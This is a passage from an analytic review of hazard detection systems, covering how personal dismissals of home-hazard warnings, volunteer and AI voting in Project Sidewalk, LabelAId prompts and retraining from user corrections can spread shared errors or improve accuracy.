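The main objection to personalisation is that people can train a detector to stop warning them about things that will hurt them. Two wheelchair users in the Accessibility Scout study were confident that they could handle most obstacles, and they often marked new concerns as irrelevant. They may have been right, but confidence is an unreliable guide to risk, according to a review of six studies summarised in *Survey on Fall Detection and Fall Prevention Using Wearable and External Sensors*. The review argued that energetic older people are more susceptible to hazards at home because they take more risks. It also concluded that removing hazards prevents falls among people with past falls and limited mobility, but apparently not among older people in general. This supports tailoring warnings to someone's abilities and history of falls more than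 to what they say they can manage.

Residents also tend to see fewer hazards than professionals do. *A Digital Tool for the Self-Assessment of Homes to Increase Age-Friendliness* compared older people's assessments of their homes with an occupational therapist's. Overall agreement was high, but it was lower for some items, including loose rugs and toilet height, and residents were not more likely than the therapist to identify a hazard on any item. Some of these disagreements may reflect a resident's particular needs, since a resident may know that an unusually low toilet suits them, but that explanation is less likely for a loose rug.

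Dismissing a warning can be correct for the person who lives in the room and still be dangerous for someone else. Suppose a grandmother deletes a warning about the pills on her bedside table because she lives alone, and her two-year-old grandson visits on Sunday. About 70,000 children a year go to US emergency departments after swallowing medicine unintentionally, most often at the age of two, according to *The Prevalence of Modifiable Parental Behaviors Associated with Inadvertent Pediatric Medication Ingestions*. Research has linked such accidents to supervision by grandparents and medicines stored within easy reach. *A Brief Educational Intervention Improves Medication Safety Knowledge in Grandparents* reports that grandparents may also have gaps in their knowledge of child safety. A participant in the Accessibility Scout study said that a fuller list would help her know what to look for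 when someone came to visit.

A user model makes this problem larger. Deleting a warning in RASSAR affects one scan, but in Accessibility Scout a rejected concern can become a general statement that shapes every later scan. If someone says that a thin carpet isn't a problem, the system might stop flagging thick ones. Huang and colleagues did not test how often this happens, so the risk is plausible but its size is unknown.

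### Keeping the facts when the person disagrees

One remedy is to replace RASSAR's single delete button with separate buttons for wrong warnings, unwanted warnings and hazards the resident has decided to live with. A system could then treat each case differently.

| Resident's answer | Resident's own report | User model | Reports for other people | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not there" | Remove the warning | No change | Remove the warning | Example of a false alarm |
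| "Not a problem for me" | Hide the warning | Record the preference | Keep the warning | None as a false alarm |
| "A problem, but I'm leaving it" | Keep it, marked as accepted | No change | Keep the warning | None as a false alarm |

None of these studies tested such buttons. Residents would have to make a finer distinction about each warning, and some would press whichever button made it go away. A mistaken "not there" would do the most damage, because it would remove a real hazard from everyone's report. A system could reduce that risk by asking for a second photograph before accepting "not there" for a serious hazard.

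Another remedy is to store what is in the room separately from what matters to each person. PassCal already does this. Its description of the scene contains no user's judgement, so it can apply another person's settings to it. Accessibility Scout tailors its search for concerns to the user, so a hazard that matters only to a visitor may never enter its records. It would need to scan the picture again with the visitor's user model or an empty one. A scan took 11 seconds and cost about two cents at March 2025 prices, so running both would be affordable. In RASSAR, the grandmother could add "young children" to her scan before Sunday.

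Using a visitor's profile raises a privacy problem. Huang and colleagues suggest that Airbnb hosts could rearrange furniture to suit a particular guest, but the guest's profile may describe their medical condition in detail. Maia and colleagues recommend keeping personal settings on the person's own device. A guest could follow that advice by scanning the host's photographs at home and asking the host only for the changes they need.

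A stricter remedy is to stop personal preferences from switching off some warnings. The check for a missing smoke alarm in Su and colleagues' rules would be a good candidate. Someone who cooks at a low counter every day has plenty of evidence about whether it suits them, but living without a smoke alarm seems fine until there is a fire. Warnings about dangers to children could also stay on, because the person who dismisses them is not the one at risk. The list would have to be short, or the app would again flag many things in a wheelchair user's house that work well for her. Even these warnings would need a "not there" button for reporting that the hazard doesn't exist, since the detector may have overlooked a smoke alarm on the ceiling.

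## Can volunteers and AI check each other's hazard reports?

When a resident deletes a warning about their own home, nobody else usually checks the decision. Streets are public, so many people can look at the same corner and compare judgements. Project Sidewalk, a research project at the University of Washington and the University of Illinois Chicago, has volunteers do this with street-level photographs. People do most of the detecting and reviewing, and AI now checks some of their work.

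The project launched its first city-wide map in Washington, DC, in 2016. By November 2026 it was running in 65 cities in 13 countries. Volunteers had explored more than 30,000 kilometres of street and placed over 1.5 million labels, and the project had recorded over 2 million votes on whether labels were right.

### Labels and votes

A volunteer moves through street imagery in a web browser and labels curb ramps, missing curb ramps, obstacles, surface problems and missing sidewalks. They can also rate a problem's severity, add tags such as "pole" and write a description. A false curb ramp label can hide a hazard, because a wheelchair user may plan a route that depends on a ramp that isn't there.

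Other volunteers then vote "agree", "disagree" or "unsure" on the label. Software groups nearby labels of the same type, so that five people's labels for one ramp appear as one ramp. Project Sidewalk's *Label Clusters API*, which supplies this grouped data, excludes a label if it has more "disagree" votes than "agree" votes, according to its documentation, so a label with no votes stays in. It also excludes labels from low-quality contributors, unless other people have confirmed them. The software can flag a contributor as low-quality if they place fewer than 37.5 labels per kilometre, or if at least 50 of their labels have votes and other users' votes put their accuracy below 60%.

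Like any selective review, voting can't raise recall. To do that, the project needs more people to search the same street. In the Washington pilot, *Project Sidewalk* (Saha, 2019) found that precision was about 70% for every group of labellers, while recall was 68% for paid workers, 61% for registered volunteers and 49% for anonymous ones. With five labellers per street, recall rose from 68% to 92%.

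That is a large gain, but if five labellers each missed 32% of the problems independently, together they would find 99.7%. The actual figure of 92% suggests that some problems are hard for everyone to see.

### When volunteers share a mistake

Volunteers can also confirm each other's false reports. *LabelAId* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that Project Sidewalk draws its labellers and validators from the same population, so the same errors can spread through the whole system. The most common mistake is labelling a driveway as a curb ramp. *Sidewalk Accessibility*, a student paper from the University of Washington, reports that other users have confirmed many of these driveway labels as correct.

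Voting corrects most random mistakes. If each voter has a 20% chance of misjudging a label, a majority of three will be wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of five about 6%. But if 60% of volunteers believe that driveways count as curb ramps, a majority of three will accept a false label 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. Adding voters then makes the result worse and the false label look better supported. Contributors' accuracy scores have the same weakness, since someone who labels every driveway as a curb ramp can score well if the voters make the same mistake.

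Comparing reports with an outside source can expose errors that votes can't. Askari (2025), in *Validating Pedestrian Infrastructure Data*, compared Project Sidewalk's data with government data for neighbourhoods in Seattle and in DuPage County, Illinois. Agreement was lowest for pedestrian signals, at 75%, and Askari concluded that the volunteers' data could be a reliable alternative to government data for most features. Government records can also be wrong or out of date, so a disagreement shows where to check again but not which source is right.

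### Tohme: easy scenes for the computer, hard ones for people

Before Project Sidewalk, the same laboratory had tried the more familiar approach of having people review what a machine detects. In *An Initial Study of Automatic Curb Ramp Detection with Crowdsourced Verification*, Hara (2013) had online workers check curb ramps that computer vision had found in street imagery, because earlier work had shown that checking took less time than labelling.

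*Tohme* (Hara, 2014) used a classifier to estimate how difficult each scene was for computer vision, then sent easy scenes to an automated pipeline and hard ones to people. The Makeability Lab, the University of Washington group behind both projects, tested the system on 1,086 intersections in four North American cities with 403 online workers. Compared with having people label everything, it took 13% less time, and its F-measure, which combines precision and recall, was 84% rather than 86%.

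The saving was modest, and Tohme could recognise only curb ramps. In *Towards Global-Scale Crowd+AI Techniques to Map and Assess Sidewalks*, Hosseini, Saugstad and colleagues (2022) also note that Tohme's training set was small, and they describe Project Sidewalk as the result of the search for something that would scale better. Sending people the scenes where the machine is likely to fail is still a sound idea, but it depends on the difficulty estimate. If the classifier mistakes a hard scene for an easy one, the people best placed to find the missed ramp never see that scene.

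### How LabelAId finds a suspect label

LabelAId reverses the roles. After a volunteer places a label, software estimates whether it is a mistake, and the volunteer decides what to do. The software bases its estimate on the label's position on the map and how the volunteer made it, such as whether they zoomed in first, and doesn't examine the picture.

Training a model to spot mistakes normally requires many expert-checked labels, which are scarce. Li and colleagues had 25,899 of these, from Seattle, Chicago and Oradell, New Jersey, and 196,052 unchecked labels. They did most of the training with the unchecked labels, in three steps.

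First, they wrote eight labelling functions, which are short rules that mark a label as probably right or probably wrong, or leave it alone. One marks a curb-ramp label in a residential area as probably wrong if it is far from any intersection, which catches many driveways mislabelled as curb ramps. Others treat a label as more trustworthy if the volunteer zoomed in, added a tag or wrote a description. The rules are crude, and most apply to few labels. The zoom rule covered 48% of labels, the tag rule 32% and the description rule 1%.

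The rules also contradict each other. A volunteer might place a missing-ramp label at an intersection, which counts in its favour, but add no tag. A simple majority would count two closely related rules as two separate pieces of evidence, so the team used Snorkel, a program that estimates how much weight each rule deserves. It chooses the weights that best explain the pattern of verdicts:

maximise over θ: P(Λ; θ) = P(Λ, *Y* = right; θ) + P(Λ, *Y* = wrong; θ)

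Here Λ is the table of verdicts from all eight rules, θ is the set of weights and other parameters, and *Y* is whether the volunteer's label is correct. Because *Y* is unknown, the program sums over both of its possible values. It outputs the probability that each label is correct.

Second, the team trained a small neural network on these imperfect probabilities. Third, they fine-tuned it for each city on 200 labels, 40 of each type, that two researchers had checked together. Even a version fine-tuned on 50 expert-checked Seattle labels was about 73% accurate and beat standard models trained on 1,000. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 81% to 91% in Oradell but only from 68% to 72% in Chicago. Volunteers in Chicago often labelled a curb ramp as missing when it only lacked the textured strip that warns blind pedestrians, and the model was poor at catching these errors.

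To correct a mistake that volunteers share, LabelAId needs knowledge from outside the crowd, which it gets from the researchers' rules and checked labels. But one rule partly undoes this by treating a label as more likely to be right if it is close to other people's labels of the same type. If ten volunteers make the same mistake in labeling a driveway, each label makes the others look more likely to be right. Closeness to other labels was the most important feature for obstacles, while for curb ramps the model relied most on distance to an intersection.

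When the model suspects a mistake, a dialog appears straight after the volunteer places the label. It gives a tip for that type of label, such as "Do not label driveways as curb ramps", and three buttons:

- "Yes, I am sure" keeps the label.
- "No, remove the label" deletes it.
- "View Common Mistakes" shows the volunteer's own label beside three or four typical errors, with a link to correct examples.

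The model is only about 100 kilobytes and runs in the browser in a few milliseconds, so the volunteer is still looking at the spot when the question appears. The dialog can't explain why the model flagged a label. One participant asked for a reason, such as the label being too far from the obstacle.

### The trial with 34 people

Li and colleagues tested the dialog on 34 people who had never used Project Sidewalk. Half used the ordinary version and half used the version with prompts. Everyone took the standard five-minute tutorial, labelled the same eight routes and saw illustrated instructions at the start of each route. Two researchers then judged all 3,574 labels.

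| Type of label | Correct without prompts | Correct with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Curb ramp | 436 of 923 (47%) | 454 of 477 (95%) |
| Missing curb ramp | 265 of 326 (81%) | 245 of 274 (89%) |
| Obstacle | 309 of 433 (71%) | 298 of 375 (79%) |
| Surface problem | 243 of 298 (82%) | 249 of 275 (91%) |
| Missing sidewalk | 94 of 111 (85%) | 72 of 82 (88%) |
| All labels | 1,347 of 2,091 (64%) | 1,318 of 1,483 (89%) |
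| All except curb ramps | 911 of 1,168 (78%) | 864 of 1,006 (86%) |

The overall improvement was 24 percentage points, but only 8 excluding curb ramps. The group without prompts placed 579 more wrong labels than the group with prompts, and 464 of those were curb ramp labels. Precision was higher with prompts for every type, but the difference was statistically significant only overall and for curb ramps and missing curb ramps. The team chose the number of participants to detect a large effect, so the smaller gains for obstacles and surface problems may be real or due to chance.

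People probably saw the tip once or twice, realised that driveways don't count as curb ramps and stopped labelling them. The prompts can't have produced the curb-ramp result one label at a time, because they appeared only 172 times in the whole trial, for all types of label. Even if every prompt had led someone to delete a false curb ramp, that would explain fewer than 40% of the 464. One participant who had been labelling driveways said that seeing the common mistakes "totally shifted my perspective". Learning from one or two tips would also explain why people who received more prompts did not have better precision.

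If so, the advice may have mattered more than the AI. No group in the trial received the driveway tip without the model, so the trial can't separate their effects. A single fixed rule might also have done nearly as well as the model for curb ramps. In the team's tests on Seattle labels, the most useful rule for curb ramps scored an F-measure of 0.94, against 0.97 for the full model. For surface problems, the most useful rule scored 0.58, against 0.86 for the full model, so the trained model is more useful where no simple rule works well.

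Another possible explanation is that the prompts made people feel watched. Eight of the 17 people with prompts felt that an AI was watching them, and none of the people without prompts did. Li and colleagues suspect that this made them more careful. Scores on a quiz about recognising sidewalk features rose by about the same amount in both groups, which is some evidence against the idea that the prompts taught people more. However, the quiz covered every type of label, so it may not have picked up a specific lesson about driveways.

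The participants were also unlike the project's usual volunteers. The team recruited them through university mailing lists and personal contacts and paid them $30 an hour, and 28 of the 34 called themselves computer experts. People with prompts took 47 minutes on average, compared with 38 for those without. The difference was not statistically significant, but times varied too much to rule out a real slowdown.

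The trial measured precision but not recall. A prompt appears only after someone has placed a label, so it can't point to a problem they missed. But prompts could lower recall if people delete correct labels or become reluctant to add doubtful ones. The totals show little sign of this. On the same routes, the 17 people without prompts averaged 79 correct labels each, and the 17 with prompts averaged 78. These counts are only a rough guide, because one person can label the same problem twice and nobody counted how many problems the routes contained.

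### How people responded to wrong prompts

The prompts were often wrong. They pointed to a real mistake 88% of the time for curb ramps and 75% for missing curb ramps, but only 36% for obstacles and 38% for surface problems, so most of the flagged labels in those last two categories were correct. Many of these prompts went to people who hadn't zoomed in or added a tag, which suggests carelessness but doesn't make a label wrong.

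Li and colleagues report that users rejected 83% of the obstacle prompts and 73% of the surface-problem prompts. They take this as a sign that people preferred their own judgement, perhaps because they had to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. But the paper doesn't report rejections of right and wrong prompts separately, so it doesn't show whether people could tell them apart.

If the rejection rates cover all prompts of each type, they imply that people dismissed many good ones. About 64% of obstacle prompts were wrong. Even if users rejected every one of those, they would have had to reject some correct prompts as well to reach 83%:

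(83% − 64%) / 36% ≈ 53%

They therefore kept at least half of the obstacle labels that the model had correctly identified as mistakes. The same calculation for surface problems gives at least 28%. (The discussion section calls 36% and 38% false-positive rates, whereas the results section gives the same figures as precision. If the discussion's wording were right, the share of correct obstacle prompts that people rejected would be even higher, at 73% or more.)

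For these two types, a project could show prompts only when the model is more confident, or leave them out until the model improves. The trial doesn't show which would work better. Some participants found the prompts distracting, so showing fewer would annoy people less, but the model would also flag fewer mistakes.

### AI guidance before people label

This kind of volunteer work needs to be adapted for cities with different streets. Lalwani, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) adapted Project Sidewalk for Chandigarh in *Towards Human-AI Accessibility Mapping in India*. Standard curb ramps are rare there, so they replaced the "Curb Ramp" label with "Curb Style", which also covers stepped and broken edges. They added tags for obstacles such as street carts and drainage channels, and removed those for fire hydrants and mailboxes. Volunteers who vote using another country's rubric could agree with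 each other and still be wrong about the street they are assessing.

The team also added AI advice at the start of each stretch of street. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the type of road and the first and last street photographs, then writes annotators a short note on what to look for, but it doesn't place any labels. For one narrow residential street, the note included advice to treat the road as the footpath and to look for parked scooters, plants and broken edges.

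Because this advice comes before the search, it could help people find problems they would otherwise miss, which LabelAId's prompts can't do directly. It could also draw their attention away from other problems. For example, the note for the residential street said to check for curb ramps only at visible crossings or intersections. If such a note is wrong, everyone who labels that street gets the same bad advice, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

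Lalwani and colleagues did not test whether the notes improved precision or recall, since they did not compare labels made with and without them. Instead, three annotators rated the notes for 50 stretches of street on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.97 for relevance, 4.40 for accuracy and 4.61 for usefulness, but on accuracy one pair's agreement was slightly worse than chance and another pair's was moderate. The team used the adapted tool to survey about 40 kilometres of street and identified 1,644 places where repairs or changes could improve access.

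### AI votes in Project Sidewalk

Project Sidewalk now also lets AI vote on volunteers' labels. Hosseini and colleagues describe an earlier image model for the project that judged human labels with an average precision of 81% and recall of 77%. According to the documentation for the project's *Validations API*, each vote is now listed as human or AI, and the project records an AI vote only when the model is confident. The project has published separate models for crosswalks, curb ramps, missing curb ramps, obstacles and surface problems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

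According to Project Sidewalk's *sidewalk-validator-ai*, the public code for training these models, each one learns from users' past votes to judge whether the label on a cropped street image is correct. This gives the project a very large training set at little cost, but the models can also learn the volunteers' mistakes. If volunteers have confirmed thousands of driveways as curb ramps, a model trained on their votes may confirm the next one with high confidence. Testing it against other votes from the same volunteers would not expose the problem, because those votes would contain the same error.

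The "agree" and "disagree" counts for each group of labels combine human and AI votes. Suppose a volunteer labels a driveway as a curb ramp, and one knowledgeable validator disagrees. The label is excluded because it has more votes against it than for it. If the AI then votes "agree", the vote is tied, and the published rule keeps tied labels. The AI vote would count as a second opinion, although it may only repeat what earlier volunteers believed.

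It would help to train, or at least test, the models on labels that experts have checked, as Li and colleagues did for LabelAId. Users can already download human and AI votes separately and see where they differ. Project Sidewalk's *Aggregate Stats by Day API* also counts AI-placed labels separately, so volunteers may increasingly check a machine's reports as well as each other's. For those labels, a human vote is a more independent check than a vote from a model trained on the same data.

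## How does a correction become training data, and does the detector improve?

A correction improves a detector only if someone saves it, checks it, trains a new model on it and confirms that the new model is better than the old one. RASSAR does none of this with a deleted warning. Project Sidewalk trains models on its volunteers' votes, and other teams have recently built fuller versions of the process. In outline, a developer would:

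1. Save the photograph, the detection (its label, position and confidence score) and the version of the model that produced it.
2. Record what the reviewer changed, and why.
3. Send disputed cases to more reviewers or an expert, and leave them out until someone settles them.
4. Add the settled examples to a dated version of the training set.
5. Train a new model on the old and new examples together.
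6. Test both models on a fixed set of pictures that users have never corrected.
7. Release the new model if it does better overall and no worse on serious hazards. Keep the old one, in case users report new errors and the developer has to go back to it.

A photograph from the moment of the warning shows whether the warning was correct, even if someone has since removed the hazard. Without it, if a resident moved a loose rug after a correct warning, a system that compared the warning with the room's new state would record a false alarm. Hospitals have a similar problem. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTwatch, which predicts which patients on a Toronto hospital's wards will deteriorate. If staff respond to an alert and the patient recovers, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. The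 researchers estimated that this lowers the model's AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, but that the losses add up. AUC measures how well the model separates patients who deteriorate from those who don't.

### What each response teaches the model

| What the reviewer did | Example for training |
|---|---|
| Confirmed a flag after checking it | A hazard |
| Deleted a flag as "not there" | A safe object that looks like a hazard |
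| Deleted a flag as unwanted | None |
| Added a missed hazard and marked its position | A hazard the model failed to recognise |
| Left a flag unreviewed | None |
| Added nothing to the rest of the picture | None, unless they searched all of it |

A deleted false alarm is a useful training example because it shows a mistake the model makes. A picture of the soy sauce bottle it misclassified as medicine will improve the model more than another picture of a bare wall. An added hazard is even more useful because the model never flagged it, so reviewing flags alone could not have supplied it.

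If a resident leaves a flag alone, the developer should treat it as neither confirmed nor rejected, because the resident may agree with it or may never have opened the report. In the earlier worked example, 49 of the detector's 67 flags were false, so a developer who treated unreviewed flags as confirmed would add hazard examples of which 73% were wrong.

Silence about the unflagged parts of a picture does subtler damage. Suppose that reviewers label a share *c* of the hazards, chosen at random, and that training treats everything else as safe. A model that fits those labels well will then learn

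score = *c* × (probability of a hazard).

If reviewers label only half the hazards, the detector's score can't exceed 0.5, even for an obvious hazard, so a detector that flags anything above 0.5 would flag almost nothing. Lowering the threshold could help, but only if the labels are missing at random. If reviewers mostly overlook faint or unusual hazards, the model is trained to treat those as safe, and changing the threshold won't correct that.

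People often leave out labels they should apply. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of text labelling, compared more than 10,000 routine human annotations with an expert's later review of the cases where people and a language model had disagreed. In that difficult subset, over 90% of the labels people had applied were correct for eight of the nine categories, but for most categories they had applied only about half of the labels they should have. A missing label was therefore weak evidence that a category did not apply.

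Duan, Kiami and colleagues (2022) ran into the same problem in an early study of Project Sidewalk's data, *Scaling Crowd+AI Sidewalk Accessibility Assessments*. They trained image models on volunteers' labels and assumed that each picture contained only the features labelled in it. About a quarter of the models' misses for curb ramps, missing curb ramps and surface problems had an obstacle nearby or in the way, and the researchers suspected that missing labels were the cause. If a volunteer had marked a bin but not the cracked pavement beside it, the picture was used in training as an example of sound pavement.

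### More labels or better ones?

Duan and colleagues also tested training only on labels that other volunteers had voted correct. For curb ramps, precision rose from 89% to 94% in Seattle and from 80% to 87% in San Pedro Garza García, Mexico. Other features showed no consistent gain. For obstacles in the Mexican city, the restriction cut the training labels from 53,361 to 5,764, and recall fell from 61% to 48%. Keeping only approved labels removes some false ones, but it also discards good labels that nobody has voted on and can't add missing ones.

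Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fine-Grained Sidewalk Accessibility Assessment with Deep Learning*, corrected the labels instead. They were training models to recognise 33 conditions that volunteers record as tags, such as a curb ramp without a textured warning strip. Four research assistants spent over 100 hours checking about 24,000 labels. They made 16,424 changes to the tags, 7,988 of which added a tag that a volunteer had left out. The team then trained one model on 80% of the cleaned labels and another on 87,495 uncleaned labels, and tested both on the remaining cleaned labels.

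The cleaned set scored highest in all four categories. The scores below are weighted F1, a version of the F-measure that gives common tags more weight. The figures for tags per label come from dividing the team's totals.

| Type of label | Tags per label, uncleaned | Tags per label, cleaned | F1 after uncleaned training | F1 after cleaned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curb ramp | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
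| Crosswalk | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Obstacle | 1.02 | 1.63 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Surface problem | 1.40 | 1.60 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The uncleaned labels had all received more "agree" than "disagree" votes, but a volunteer who agrees that a label marks a curb ramp hasn't necessarily checked whether its tags are complete. The scores fell furthest for curb ramps and crosswalks, where volunteers had applied fewer than half as many tags per label as the research assistants did. This suggests that missing tags were a main cause of the drop, though the team didn't test this separately.

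Thresholds may explain part of the drop. If volunteers applied about 44% of the curb-ramp tags they should have, then by the formula above, a condition needs a true probability of about 0.68 to reach a score of 0.3, the lowest threshold the team allowed. Thresholds can't explain the whole drop, because average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, also fell.

The larger dataset gave better results for trees (0.79 against 0.75) and vegetation (0.89 against 0.84), but worse results for brick and cobblestone surfaces (0.51 against 0.91). A project with 100 hours available would benefit from checking a small sample of every tag first, then cleaning the tags that volunteers most often leave out.

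*RAMPNET* (O'Meara, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) labels street panoramas using the curb ramp coordinates that some cities publish, rather than crowdsourced labels. For each panorama, the software finds every recorded ramp within 35 metres, cuts out the strip of the picture facing each one, and uses an image model to locate the ramp within the strip. This produced 849,895 labels in 214,376 panoramas from New York, Portland and Bend, Oregon. Against 1,000 panoramas that the team labelled by hand, the automatic labels had 94.0% precision and 92.5% recall.

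The team then trained a second model to find ramps from the picture alone, so it would work in cities with no published list. Its average precision was 0.924, compared with 0.380 on the same panoramas for an earlier detector trained on Project Sidewalk's labels. The new detector also had a newer architecture, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

The automatic labels depended on a small set of panoramas that people had labelled thoroughly. The team first trained the model that locates ramps on 20,698 Project Sidewalk panoramas, whose labels are incomplete because volunteers may label a ramp from one viewpoint and not from the next. The model reached 77.2% precision and 76.7% recall. The team then trained it further on 312 panoramas in which someone had labelled every ramp, which raised precision to 87.0% and recall to 89.0%. Those 312 came from the three cities RampNet covers,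 whereas the volunteers' panoramas came from 12 US cities, so some of the gain may come from training on local streets. Even so, a few hundred fully labelled panoramas can help a lot when a project already has thousands of partly labelled ones.

Official records can be imprecise or wrong. Only three of the eight city lists the team inspected gave positions precise enough to use. In a sample of 100 errors in the automatic labels, 17 involved disagreements with the government data, such as a city listing a ramp that didn't exist. The method also needs an existing list of locations, and nobody keeps one for loose rugs.

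### Finding the hazards that the detector missed

In the worked example, selective review covers only the 67 flags and leaves the other 933 items unchecked, including two hazards. The training set gains up to 18 examples of hazards that the detector can already find and none of the kind it misses. Repeating the loop could make the detector better at telling soy sauce from medicine while it continued to miss kitchen counters.

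A random audit of the unflagged items would find few missed hazards. A reviewer who checked 5% of them, or about 47, would find 0.1 missed hazards on average, and nine audits in ten would find none. Collecting ten missed hazards would mean checking about 4,700 items.

Random audits are therefore a poor source of training examples, but they can measure recall. Suppose audits of 100 homes like the worked example find ten missed hazards in total. Since the audits covered 5% of the unflagged items, the detector probably missed about 200 hazards. It found 1,800, so its recall is about 90%. Because this estimate is based on only ten hazards, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 95%. The calculation also assumes that the auditors overlook nothing.

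Active learning is meant to get more out of each check by choosing which items people label. The most common form, uncertainty sampling, picks the items for which the model's predictions are least certain. Another approach is to search for cases similar to a hazard the detector is known to have missed.

| How to choose unflagged items | What it finds | What it overlooks | Can it measure recall? |
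|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Every kind of miss, in proportion to how common it is | Most misses, unless the audit is very large | Yes |
| Lowest confidence | Hazards that the model nearly flagged | Confident mistakes | No |
| Similarity to a known miss | Repeated failures with a shared cause | Failures that nobody has noticed yet | No |

Uncertainty sampling fails on errors like RASSAR's missed counters. The counter-height rule never ran on them, so there was no borderline result to sample. Someone had to measure a kitchen to discover the problem. After that, a search for objects labelled "storage" at about counter height in rooms with a sink would probably have found most of the other missed counters.

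### CompliVision: asking people about the uncertain cases

*General Hazard Detection* (Ng, Lim and colleagues, 2026) applied active learning to workplace and traffic hazards. Its dataset, CompliVision, has 3,006 photographs of roads, construction sites and warehouses. Each photograph comes with five sets of safety rules, on subjects such as ladders or protective equipment. The model must decide whether the scene complies with each set, violates it or is unrelated to it.

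The team gave LLaVA, an open vision-language model, two prompts about each picture. One asked only for an answer. The other asked the model to consider first whether the rule applied, and to report its confidence. If the two answers differed or the confidence was low, a person supplied the label. Otherwise the model's answer became the label, unchecked. The team trained the model on the human and model labels together, then repeated the process with more pictures.

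| Setting | Human labels, full labelling | Macro F1 | Human labels, active learning | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4,035 | 0.837 | 1,054 | 0.842 |
| Construction | 3,995 | 0.838 | 1,362 | 0.839 |
| Warehouse | 4,000 | 0.750 | 1,246 | 0.875 |

Macro F1 gives the three possible answers equal weight. Models trained with about a quarter to a third as many human labels did as well or better. The warehouse result looks too good, since replacing two-thirds of the human labels with a model's guesses shouldn't by itself raise the score by 12 points. It may reflect a poor training run with the full labels, and Ng and colleagues report only one score for each setting. They also didn't compare their method with labelling the same number of examples chosen at random. Their result is good evidence that the model needed fewer than about 4,000 human labels, but weaker evidence that uncertainty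 was the right way to choose which examples people labelled.

The main risk is that the model mislabels an example with high confidence, because that label is then treated as correct in training. In the last traffic round, people labelled 38 of the 1,000 new examples and the model labelled the rest. The software gives a model's label less weight if it differs from the label of the most similar group of human-labelled examples. The team doesn't report how many of the model's labels were wrong. Violations made up 16% of the dataset, partly because the team had searched for pictures of them. Where hazards are rarer, a model could confidently mislabel most of them and still have high overall accuracy.

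CompliVision's results also support recording the reason for a correction. When the team added written explanations, but no new labels, to the first 1,500 training examples, macro F1 rose from 0.795 to 0.843 for traffic, from 0.768 to 0.808 for construction and from 0.773 to 0.840 for warehouses.

### Sidewalk Stewards: searching for a pattern of failure

Cobeli, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Sidewalk Stewards*, built a tool for correcting Tile2Net, software that maps sidewalks from aerial photographs. They first looked for patterns in its mistakes by comparing its output for Boston with the city's own map. In 47% of the tiles (small squares of the map) they inspected, the software misplaced the edge of a sidewalk beside vegetation, and in 38% it left a gap in the mapped sidewalk where a driveway crossed it.

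The driveway errors came from the training data. The maps used to create it marked driveways as breaks in the sidewalk, so the model learned to leave gaps there. More labels that followed the same convention would have reinforced the mistake. An analyst who sees that the gaps are all at driveways can change the convention, which someone correcting one gap at a time might never think to do.

The tool shows a map of where Tile2Net is uncertain. A second image model estimates how much of each tile is tree canopy, buildings or driveway. An analyst can then filter for tiles with, say, high uncertainty and heavy tree cover, and browse them in a gallery. Where the mapped sidewalks have gaps, the tool proposes links between loose ends less than 60 metres apart. The analyst accepts, adjusts or rejects each link, after checking a street-level photograph if necessary. A separate repair model learns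 from the corrections and redraws the sidewalks in problem areas.

The team tested repair models on 1,151 Boston tiles kept out of training. Recall here is the share of true sidewalk area that a model found, ignoring small offsets.

| Tiles, by Tile2Net's own recall | Tile2Net | After 20 Boston corrections | After 20 Recife corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| 25% to 50% | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
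| 50% to 75% | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Above 75% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Twenty corrections helped a lot on the hardest tiles, but recall overstates the improvement. On those tiles, the overlap between the predicted and true sidewalks (their shared area divided by their combined area) rose only from 0.03 to 0.22, so the repair model must also have drawn a lot of sidewalk where there was none. On the easiest tiles, the overlap fell slightly, from 0.91 to 0.88. A developer could limit that loss by using the repair model only where Tile2Net is uncertain. Ten corrections gave higher recall on the hardest tiles than twenty did (0.61), which suggests that the choice of examples matters a lot when there are so few.

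Corrections from Recife, Brazil, barely improved detection in Boston. Duan and colleagues had found in 2022 that the distance between cities mattered less when the cities were alike. Their model found 77% of the features in Columbus, Ohio, without any training data from there. For obstacles in San Pedro Garza García, Mexico, a model trained only on US cities had 42% recall, compared with 61% for one trained on local labels. Stepped sidewalks are a common obstacle there, and the US pictures contained few of them. A home detector may likewise miss hazards that are common in other countries if most of its corrections come from one country's kitchens.

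Cobeli and colleagues also timed 17 graduate researchers correcting tiles with their tool and with QGIS, standard mapping software. The researchers took 241 seconds on average with the new tool and estimated that they had finished 86% of the work, compared with 283 seconds and 68% with QGIS. But they started from the repair model's output in the new tool and from Tile2Net's original output in QGIS, so the differences reflect the combined effect of the model and the interface.

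### When reviewers pass on the model's mistakes

A reviewer who accepts a false flag adds a wrong example to the next model's training data. The reviewer in the earlier worked example kept 16.2 real hazards and 9.8 false alarms on average, so 38% of the flags they confirmed for training would be wrong. Of the 41 flags they removed, only 1.8, or about 4%, were real hazards. When most flags are false, a developer can trust an ordinary reviewer's deletions more than their confirmations, and should have a second reviewer check the confirmations first. The few wrong deletions still matter, because each one trains the model to ignore a hazard it had found.

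*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) simulated what happens when such mistakes accumulate. The study used about 31,000 hospital records to predict which intensive-care patients would die within 48 hours, and updated the model every year from 1999 to 2019. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death, the simulation could record a death as the true outcome and train the next model on that record. In the worst case, where every false alarm was recorded as a death, the models deteriorated over the years. Scores based on the corrupted records can stay stable or even improve during this decline, because the model is increasingly predicting its own earlier output.

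In the simulation, catching a random half of the false alarms protected later models better than raising the threshold until the model made half as many. But real reviewers don't catch a random half. They probably catch the obvious mistakes and accept the convincing ones, which are the ones that most need to be corrected in retraining.

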